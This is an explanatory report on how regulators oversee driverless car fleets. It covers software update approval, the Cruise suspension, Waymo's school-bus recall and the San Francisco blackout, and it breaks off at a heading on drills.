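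NASA showed in the 2000s that an aircraft can learn in flight, using a research F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the controls after simulated damage. An airliner that could adapt to a damaged wing might save lives in a rare emergency. But if every aircraft learned separately, airliners that started out identical would come to behave slightly differently. A safe flight by one would then be weaker evidence that the others were safe, and after a crash, investigators would have to reconstruct what that particular aircraft had learned.

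Driverless taxis' models also stay fixed between updates, but a taxi company may replace them every few weeks.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

A change control plan covers only changes its author foresaw. Suppose the taxi company in the cargo bicycle example had written a plan in January. If the plan allowed retraining only for new models of car, the company would have needed a new approval before it could fix the problem. If it allowed retraining for "any new road user", the company could have started retraining at once, but the authority would have approved a change without knowing what it involved.

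A plan can partly avoid this by specifying the tests without naming the object. It could allow retraining for any new type of bicycle, provided that the new version recognises at least 99.9% of those bicycles from 100 feet away in recordings from several districts. Whoever writes the plan then has to foresee the kind of change, but not the parcel firm's decision to buy white boxes. This wouldn't work for adding a new sensor, for example, which might need tests that nobody has designed yet.

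Even a foreseen change can have an unforeseen effect, such as the retrained taxis' sharp braking beside parcel lockers. A general limit on hard braking might have revealed this if the test routes included such lockers, but no bicycle test would have. The company could also release each version to a twentieth of its cars first, so that any fault the tests missed affects fewer people. A small decline would still take a long time to show up in the counts.

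The tests in a plan can also become outdated. Suppose a sepsis model's plan, written in 2019, allowed retraining but required each version to do well on records from 2018. In 2020 the pandemic changed what a fever was likely to indicate, so a version that suited the new patients might have failed the test even though an outdated one passed. The FDA therefore recommends that makers explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. Replacing the whole test set would make it hard to compare versions over time, so it is better to report results on both old and new records.

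### When old evidence still counts

Frequent updates make part of the existing safety evidence stale, because each version drives few miles before the next one replaces it. How far the older miles still count depends on how likely the update is to have made the cars worse. Suppose a taxi company's records show that one update in 20 does so, and that the old version's true rate was 0.05 serious injuries per million miles. Before the new version has driven anywhere, there is a 5% chance that the update is bad. Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after 5 million miles without a serious injury:

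| Effect of a bad update | Chance that a bad version drives 5 million miles without a serious injury | Remaining chance that the update is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the rate | 61% | 3.9% |
| Raises the rate tenfold | 8% | 0.6% |

A few million miles can therefore almost rule out a disastrous update, but they provide little evidence about one that doubles the risk. To rule out a doubling, the company still has to argue that the new version behaves like the old one. The 5% starting figure has to come from a reliable record of past updates, and a company without such a record has a weaker case for counting miles driven before the update.

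Engineers can test the argument by running recorded trips through both versions. If the versions make different decisions in only 2,000 of a million scenes, the engineers can concentrate on those. The test is limited because a recording can't show how a cyclist would have reacted if the car had moved differently.

A change to the system can invalidate some of the safety evidence but not the rest. When a company retrains its cars' object-recognition software, its old brake tests are still valid, but its figures on how well the cars recognise cyclists are not. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method of examining each claim in a safety case can help to identify which evidence still applies.

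## What can a regulator do once a fault is found?

A regulator that finds a fault in self-driving cars has options ranging from questioning the company to revoking its permit. Mild measures need little evidence, but they usually leave the cars on the road in the meantime. Severe measures remove the danger immediately, but they also halt a service that may be safer than the human drivers who would replace it. American regulators faced this choice with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo in 2025 and 2026.

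### The range of powers

The main powers over driverless cars in the United States are, from mildest to most severe:

| Power | Who holds it | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | NHTSA, California DMV | A reason to ask, but no evidence of a fault |
| Investigation | NHTSA | A credible sign of a possible safety defect |
| Recall, usually by software update | The company, or NHTSA by order | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety |
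| Limits on fleet size, area, hours or weather | California DMV | A judgement that public safety requires the limit |
| Suspension of a permit | California DMV | An unreasonable risk to the public, or a breach of the rules such as misleading the department |
| Revocation of a permit | California DMV | Similar grounds, but the company loses the permit for good unless it wins a new one |

NHTSA can open an inquiry on very little evidence. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the record that opened one of the inquiries described below, lists a single incident with no crash or injury and cites a news report as the source.

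If a company refuses to recall its vehicles, NHTSA has to order the recall and may have to prove the defect in court, which can take years. Nearly all recalls are therefore voluntary, often after pressure from the agency. When the defect is in software, the company can repair every car over the air, sometimes before it files the recall. The filing still matters because it records the fault, the vehicles affected and the repair. If NHTSA later doubts the repair, it can open a "recall query", which may lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

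A permit shifts the burden to the company, which has to keep meeting the permit's conditions. The DMV can therefore suspend a service faster than NHTSA could win a case over a recall, although suspension is more severe. The older grounds for suspension in the California Code of Regulations include misleading information in a permit application. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also act when a company fails to answer a request for information, or when the department has good cause to find that the company's testing poses an unreasonable risk. The word "unreasonable" gives the department a lot of discretion.

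NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so it has no permit to suspend. A city or school district may have no power. Texas, for instance, has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides around the clock. Within days, according to the California State Assembly, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend or revoke the company's permits but had no formal power to do anything milder. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

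On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers had designed the manoeuvre to clear the road after a minor collision, which is often the right thing to do. Halving the fleet halved the chance, on a given day, of a crash that would trigger the fault, but any car in such a crash would still behave just as badly.

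Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that investigated for the company later found that a poor internet connection had disrupted some of the showings, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging, leaving officials to notice it themselves. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

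On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials could establish the second without explaining what was wrong with the software, by comparing what Cruise had told them with what the car had recorded.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports, and that November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The state utilities commission had already fined it $112,500.

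Together these penalties come to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis late in 2024. General Motors also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably not the only cause.

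### California's graded restrictions

Before its 2026 rules, the DMV had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Its mildest formal measure was a suspension, which gave it a strong reason to wait. In August 2023, short of suspending Cruise, it could only ask the company to cooperate, and Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet. The new rules let the DMV order such a cut. It can also restrict a company's cars to certain areas, hours, types of road and weather conditions, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. A company that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data on how it has corrected the problem.

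A limit that matches the fault disrupts service much less than a general one. Suppose a fleet's cars misjudge other vehicles only in heavy rain, which accounts for 5% of their miles. Parking the cars in heavy rain would prevent all the resulting incidents and remove 5% of the service, while halving the fleet would prevent only half the incidents and remove half the service. If the regulator doesn't know that rain is the trigger, a smaller fleet may be the best it can do. A mild measure can also reassure officials when they should be doing more. Cruise had already halved its fleet when the October crash happened.

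Other parts of the system are less complete. The police notices of noncompliance carry no set penalty, and the State Assembly's paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one. The utilities commission has its own requirements for robotaxis (Inside Global Tech, 2026), so one state agency can still let a company expand while another has concerns about its cars.

Local emergency officials have a faster but narrower power. They can declare an area off limits during an emergency, and the California DMV requires companies to direct their cars out of it within two minutes.

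### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign, because children may be crossing. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's record, the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and passed the extended stop sign on the far side.

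NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done this before. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses were already recording violations, which the school district reported to the police, according to Education Week (2026).

Waymo had also noticed the fault, which it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident, though the report doesn't give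 the location. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events.

Waymo, a television station and a school district all detected the fault within weeks of each other. The federal regulator learned of it from the television station. No car had hit anything, so the crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report the violations.

#### The update and the recall

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a software fix without waiting for its next regular release, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin school district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's demand that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee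 that its cars would obey the law. A district official said Waymo "disagreed".

Some of the cars involved in the five violations may not have had the new software yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. This possibility weakens the violations as evidence against the repair. To judge the repair, an investigator would need to know which software version each car was running.

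Four days after the lawyer's letter, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had paused or would pause during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. NHTSA did not order a pause. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The filing on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, and listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did.

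Waymo has accepted temporary limits for other faults. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a repair, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving when its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones there. A pause at school hours would have been a similar measure, but Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours, and it was already working on a repair.

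#### Violations after the repair

The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported a total of 20 in Austin by early December, and School Transportation News reported 24 by mid-January.

One of these, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate explanation. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

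These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB warns that they may change. It determines probable cause later, in a formal conclusion about why something happened. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the finding, because the NTSB had reported the assistant's wrong answer but had not determined the cause. Investigators may still ask why the software needed to query the assistant, what the assistant could see, and why one mistaken reply was enough to set the car moving.

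On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The query replaces the October 2025 investigation and is not a finding that the repair failed. That month the NTSB was also still investigating the school bus incidents and had not announced a probable cause. Both agencies are separately examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

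### How anyone could know that the repair worked

Waymo changed its software so that its cars would no longer put getting out of a bus's way above staying still. The update may have worked as intended. If the car on 12 January moved only because a person gave it the wrong answer, the update could be sound and the car would still have broken the law. A company tends to define a remedy by the cause it has found, but its cars may fail to stay stopped for other reasons. A regulator should therefore check whether the cars now stay stopped while children cross the road, as well as whether the company has fixed the cause it found.

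The public counts can't establish whether the cars became less likely to commit violations. Austin had listed 19 violations by 20 November. Even if all of them came after the faulty release spread in mid-September, that is only about two a week. Five more followed by mid-January, in roughly five weeks of school, or about one a week. The rate seems to have halved, but if it had stayed at two a week, there would still have been about a 7% chance of five or fewer violations in that time. The counts also leave out how many miles the cars drove in Austin.

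NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair is equally hard to interpret. About nine school weeks passed between mid-September and the repair, and about 35 between the repair and the recall query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the true totals are confidential. Even a lower rate would not prove that the repair was adequate, since a car that still passes school buses is dangerous.

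Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but Waymo is cited only if a camera or an officer records the violation and the police act on it. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The missing figure is the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars commit violations in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. If each of 3,000 cars encountered one stopped bus a week, the fleet would reach that number in ten school weeks. Waymo could count the encounters from its own logs, but its cars might fail to log a bus they did not recognise. NHTSA could check for this by comparing the logs with a sample of recordings from the buses' cameras, which don't depend on Waymo's software.

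Such a count would also allow a fair comparison with human drivers. Austin's buses recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that human drivers committed the vast majority. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo taxis, so these totals don't establish which is more likely to pass a given bus.

### Diagnosis when one network does all the driving

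Waymo's engineers could trace the first fault to the part of the software that predicts what other road users will do. Investigators could trace the Pony.ai crash even more precisely, to a single diagnostic function. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The function had wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference between two numbers as an error in the car's location. The company corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

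Faults are much harder to trace in end-to-end driving systems, the single-model approach that Japan described to the UN working group. If such a car passes a school bus, there may be no separate record of whether it failed to detect the stop arm, misjudged what the bus would do or chose a bad path.

Investigators begin a diagnosis by replaying the recorded trip through the same version of the model. The result may vary between runs because some models choose at random among plausible paths, and because computer chips can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The recording may also lack image detail or information that the model carried over from earlier seconds. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, investigators have a 37% chance of missing it in 100 replays, and would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

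They can then edit the scene and see what changes the outcome. In this invented example, a car with an end-to-end model has passed a school bus:

| Change to the recorded scene | Replays in which the car passes the bus |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 100 |
| Stop arm erased | 31 of 100 |
| Flashing lights switched off | 68 of 100 |
| Lorry waiting behind the car removed | 4 of 100 |

The model seems to respond to the lights but hardly at all to the stop arm, and a vehicle waiting behind makes it much more likely to drive on. Investigators would have to repeat the test on other recordings, because an edited image can look unnatural and change the model's behaviour for that reason alone.

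Engineers can also test whether the model's internal activity contains information about the stop arm, although the model may hold that information without using it. They can retrain the model without certain examples, such as those where drivers edged past a stopped delivery van, and see whether the fault goes away. Retraining is expensive, however, and changes other behaviour too.

Investigators end up with a description of when the fault occurs, which may be enough for a temporary limit on the cars but provides less support for a permanent repair. Engineers who correct a rounding error can explain why it will not recur, but if they retrain a network on more school buses, they have to demonstrate the improvement by testing the network on many different buses, streets and kinds of traffic. Regulators could reasonably ask for more evidence after retraining, and require companies to keep the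 exact model version and everything needed to run it again. Some end-to-end systems also produce labels or written explanations alongside their driving decisions. These can give investigators ideas to test, but the explanation may not match what produced the decision.

### Independent investigators

NHTSA investigates to decide whether a company has to repair something, so the company has reason to be guarded. The NTSB only has to find out what happened and recommend improvements. It can look beyond the manufacturer, at the remote assistant's training or the layout of the road. Its conclusion about probable cause can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB makes organisations that were involved in the incident parties to its investigation, which in the school bus case means Waymo and the Austin school district. This gives investigators access to people who understand the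 system, but it also lets the company take part in the inquiry into its own product. NTSB investigations also take time because they are thorough.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a similar role for inspectors, who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to understand and reduce the risks, without assigning blame or liability. They can enter premises, examine vehicles and require people to provide information. The Secretary of State for Transport appoints them, so they are less independent of government than the NTSB, which is a separate agency.

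The Act also covers the kind of conduct that ended Cruise's service. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information when required to provide it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years if the offence leads to a death or serious injury. The offence can also apply to the individual the company has named as responsible for its information. In the Cruise case, however, the federal agreement that ended the prosecution was with the company alone. Personal liability gives managers a reason to correct an incomplete account, though it may also lead them to send every answer through lawyers first.

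Most of this has not yet taken effect. The British government said in June 2025 that it would allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. No court has yet decided how much a company must volunteer under the new offence, and the inspectors have no track record to compare with the NTSB's.

### Staff and expertise

A regulator needs staff to use these powers. In spring 2025, a government programme that paid federal employees to leave was set to reduce NHTSA's staff from 772 to 555, a loss of 28%. These figures cover the whole agency, which also sets vehicle standards and runs road safety campaigns. Only a small part of it investigates automated driving.

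The workload is growing. NHTSA's forecasts of reportable crashes add up to about 175 a week. At two hours each, reading the reports alone would keep ten engineers busy full time. The school bus inquiry began on 17 October 2025 and didn't reach the recall query until 6 November 2026. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have driven about 110 million miles in that time.

The opening record of that inquiry names one investigator and the officials who reviewed and approved it. Others may well have helped, but the company had a safety board, a field safety committee and the engineers who wrote the software. Most federal salaries are also capped at a little under $200,000 a year, which is less than an experienced machine learning engineer can earn at such a company.

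NHTSA could hire outside laboratories for tests that need rare skills, or require companies to pay for independent tests. Either would help it diagnose faults. An agency still needs enough experts of its own to choose the right tests and recognise flawed results, and it can't hire them in the week after a serious crash.

### The cost of stopping a safer system

Companies have a serious argument against early suspension. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road sends passengers back to more dangerous drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, and the company also compared its repaired software with human drivers.

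Based on the IIHS figures on injury crashes, there would be roughly 2.4 more injury crashes a week if human drivers took over all of Waymo's two million weekly miles. But that assumes people would replace every mile, and only about half of Waymo's miles in California had a passenger on board. If passengers drove themselves instead, without the empty trips between fares, there would be about one extra injury crash a week. The true figure probably lies between the two, because some passengers would take human-driven taxis, which also travel empty, while others would take the bus or stay at home.

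This is a good reason not to suspend a whole fleet with a strong safety record over a fault that affects a small part of its driving, but a much weaker reason to refuse a narrow limit. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's miles were in Austin and a pause at school hours removed a third of those. Even by the higher estimate, the pause would have led to one extra injury crash about every 12 weeks, but it would have prevented one or two illegal passes a week. None of these passes had injured anyone, and nobody knows how often such a pass leads to a car hitting a child. A short pause until Waymo showed that the repair worked would therefore have been a reasonable precaution, though the figures don't prove that it would have prevented more harm than it caused.

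The argument also depends on the company having its own safety record. A company that has driven only two million miles can't rely on Waymo's results. Before its permits were suspended, Cruise had also published figures suggesting that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. If a good average safety record protected a company from any restriction, the company would have less reason to fix a known fault quickly.

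The claim that a fleet is safer than human drivers is weakest when the company has misled the regulator, because the claim relies on the company's own mileage and crash descriptions. A regulator that has caught the company leaving out part of a crash has reason to doubt the fleet's average safety record as well.

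## How can regulators prepare for situations nobody has described?

Investigations, recalls and permit limits work only after somebody has found a fault. Regulators can also limit the harm from events nobody has described, mainly by controlling how a fleet stops, how fast it grows and who can take charge of it. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what happens when these preparations are weak.

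### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The outage affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California must. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

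Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., shortly after sunset, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

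SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency crews. The agency wrote it with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared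 with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

### The hearing and the state inquiries

Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 and took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company said it could now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars would not need to request help at each dark signal. It declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would add more staff.

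The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, asked Waymo similar questions in January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative at first withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed the figures voluntarily but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. It also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

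The California Public Utilities Commission has so far proposed no emergency-planning rule in response. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers matters such as permit reinstatement and airports, and leaves the proceeding open.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows a gap in how two authorities handled the blackout as Waymo's service grew. The DMV had approved a much larger operating area on 21 November 2025, a month before the power failed. When Waymo then asked the commission for permission to carry paying passengers there, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, and gave the blackout as an example. The commission's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions,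 found its description of its procedures "responsive" without testing whether the procedures work, and approved the expansion on 14 August 2026.

### Was the blackout foreseeable?

Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" the day after it happened. Warning signs are easy to pick out after an accident, so the claim needs evidence from before 20 December.

Regulators can do quite a lot to prepare. Waymo had programmed its cars for dark traffic signals and had been through smaller power cuts. In June 2025, during another emergency, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. The law professors Matthew Wansley and Bryant Walker Smith urged regulators in an October 2025 paper to make robotaxi companies take part in emergency simulations. Smith recalls in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that they had asked for plans that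 allow for "overwhelmed remote assistants", which is almost exactly what went wrong.

Three different kinds of event can surprise a regulator, and each needs a different response:

- **An unknown event** is one that nobody has thought of. In 2023, activists discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Few engineers would have had that on a list.
- **A known event at an unknown scale** is familiar, but larger than anyone has dealt with. Waymo said it had set up its confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. They stopped working when hundreds of cars sent them at once.
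- **A known event that nobody had to plan for** is one where the danger is clear but no rule makes anyone prepare. California required companies to explain to firefighters how to deal with one of their cars. It did not require proof that a company could deal with hundreds of stranded cars.

The blackout was mainly a planning failure of the last kind, made worse by its scale. Koopman was therefore right about the event, although Waymo could have estimated the size of the backlog and an outsider who didn't know how many assistants it had could not. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman calls the episode an "operational management failure", which fits the evidence better than a failure of the driving software.

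Six months later, Waymo had trouble during a scheduled event, the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026, which drew more than 100,000 people. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars and that some ran out of power and needed towing. An update that helps cars cross dark intersections did not help here. A regulator that only requires a fix for each past emergency will still be unprepared for the next one, so it also needs measures that work whatever the cause.

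### A safe default state

When an autonomous car encounters something it can't handle, it should enter a state that is acceptable in almost any situation. Engineers can design and test this state without knowing what will trigger it. For road vehicles, this has usually meant stopping, because a stationary car can't run anyone over.

Stopping is a poor default in a traffic lane, and it can be deadly on the route to a fire. The ambulance was late because a car had stopped out of caution. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard for where and how the car stops. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify as a vehicle that can manage without a human.

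A better default is a ranked list. The car first leaves the intersection, then tries to reach a legal parking place, then the edge of the road, and stops in the lane only if nothing else is possible. It should be able to do this without a connection, because a power cut can also bring down the mobile network. Smith points out that no remote assistant could have helped in that case.

A regulator should also ask what happens if every car uses the default at once. One taxi at the kerb is harmless, but 200 on the same few streets could close an evacuation route. Some pictures from the blackout showed Waymo cars blocking one another.

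### Correlated failure and remote staff

A correlated failure is the same fault appearing in many units at once because they share software or a service. Staffing that is ample on normal days becomes inadequate in such an emergency. The numbers in the example below are invented.

A fleet of 800 taxis sends an average of 10 requests for help a minute. Ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and the assistants will soon catch up. The company seems to have twice the staff it needs.

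Then the power fails, and all the cars meet dark signals at the same time. Requests rise to 25 a minute. If requests arrive at a rate *a* and staff answer them at a lower rate *s*, the backlog after *t* minutes is (*a* − *s*)*t*, and a new request has to wait (*a* − *s*)*t*/*s* minutes. After an hour:

| Assistants | Answers per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
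| 11 | 22 | 180 | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 24 | 60 | 2.5 minutes |
| 13 | 26 | no steady build-up | about a minute |

Three more assistants would have prevented the jam. With only the original ten, clearing the 300 waiting cars takes another 30 minutes, even if requests fall back to 10 a minute after that hour. This delay may partly explain why so many of San Francisco's reports came after Waymo suspended the service.

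The formula leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. A car that is already waiting sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But waiting cars block other cars, which then need help too. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting requests can make delays spiral. For example, if five taxis are stuck behind a sixth, answering the five first doesn't get any of them moving.

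Larger fleets are more exposed when many cars need help at once. Random variation matters less in a large group, so a company with 3,200 taxis and 40 requests a minute gets roughly the same protection on normal days from staff who can answer 60. The larger company saves money by staffing for one and a half times its average load, while the smaller company staffed for twice its average, but this leaves it with too small a reserve for a blackout. If a blackout multiplies requests by two and a half in both fleets, then after half an hour 150 of the smaller company's 800 cars are waiting, and 1,200 of the larger company's 3,200. A regulator should therefore set the requirement for spare staff by the number of cars that could need help together. The spare staff could be employees with other jobs who are trained to step in, but they have to be reachable when the phones and the power are out.

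Reducing the number of requests is often easier. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests, and it gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. Both measures are sensible but specific to power cuts. An alert for a sudden rise in requests of any kind would also have covered the fireworks.

### Staged expansion and fleet caps

If a fleet grows in steps, an unknown fault first causes damage while the fleet is small. The California DMV already requires stages. Under its 2026 rules, a company with light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service.

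However, miles are the wrong measure for correlated failure. Twenty cars can cover 50,000 miles in about a month, but so few cars will never overload a help desk. Each step should instead depend on the size of the fleet, and before each one the company should show that its staff and its default state can cope with the larger number. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) supports a related idea, performance-based permits, in which a company's results determine whether it may expand.

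Good results at one stage can also be misleading. Waymo's confirmation requests had caused no problems in small outages, but that was little evidence of how they would work in a large one. Severe emergencies are also rare, so a fleet may pass through every stage before it encounters one.

Even if the stages reveal nothing, the regulator could limit the damage by capping how many cars in one district depend on the same software, control centre or depot. If the cap were 400, one company's bad update could strand at most 400 cars there. The regulator doesn't need to predict what will go wrong, but the cap restricts the service every day and helps on only a few days, so passengers may wait longer or drive themselves.

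Dividing the district between two companies helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two fleets with different software may still use the same mobile network, and both use the same traffic lights. During the blackout, Waymo's depots also lost power. Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but they had human drivers on board, so their performance is weak evidence of how a second driverless fleet would have done.

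### Emergency zones and manual control

Local officials may see an emergency before any company does. Under California's emergency geofencing rule, they can then send an electronic message closing an area to the companies' cars, without having to explain what has happened. Companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of the area, and no more cars may enter.

San Francisco was already sending less formal messages of this kind in 2025. On the evening of the blackout, it told companies at 5:32 and again at 5:37 p.m. to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocked the street anyway, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold. The new rules add a two-minute deadline and the threat of permit restrictions. But the deadline applies to the company's instruction to its cars, and a car boxed in by traffic can't obey it. The rule suits a fire on one block better than a disaster across a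 third of the city, where hundreds of cars would drive through dark intersections at once. It also works only if officials have time to define the zone.

The same rules require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds starting 1 July 2026, according to the California State Assembly. The average call during the blackout took five minutes. A quick answer helps only if the person who picks up can get the car moved, and the hotline is busiest when the remote assistants are also busiest.

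If all else fails, somebody at the scene has to move the car. San Francisco's firefighters try hand signals first, then talk to the company through the car's speaker, and take control themselves if the company can't move it remotely. Taking control works almost regardless of why the car stopped, but it handles one car at a time and takes a firefighter away from the fire. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the blackout, while city records list at least four. Manual control can also fail. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor, Daniel Lurie, cited reports that the overrides "did not work as designed" on 4 July. An override that is easy for a firefighter to use may also be easy for a thief, so it needs a way to identify the user that still works offline.

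### Drills and stress tests

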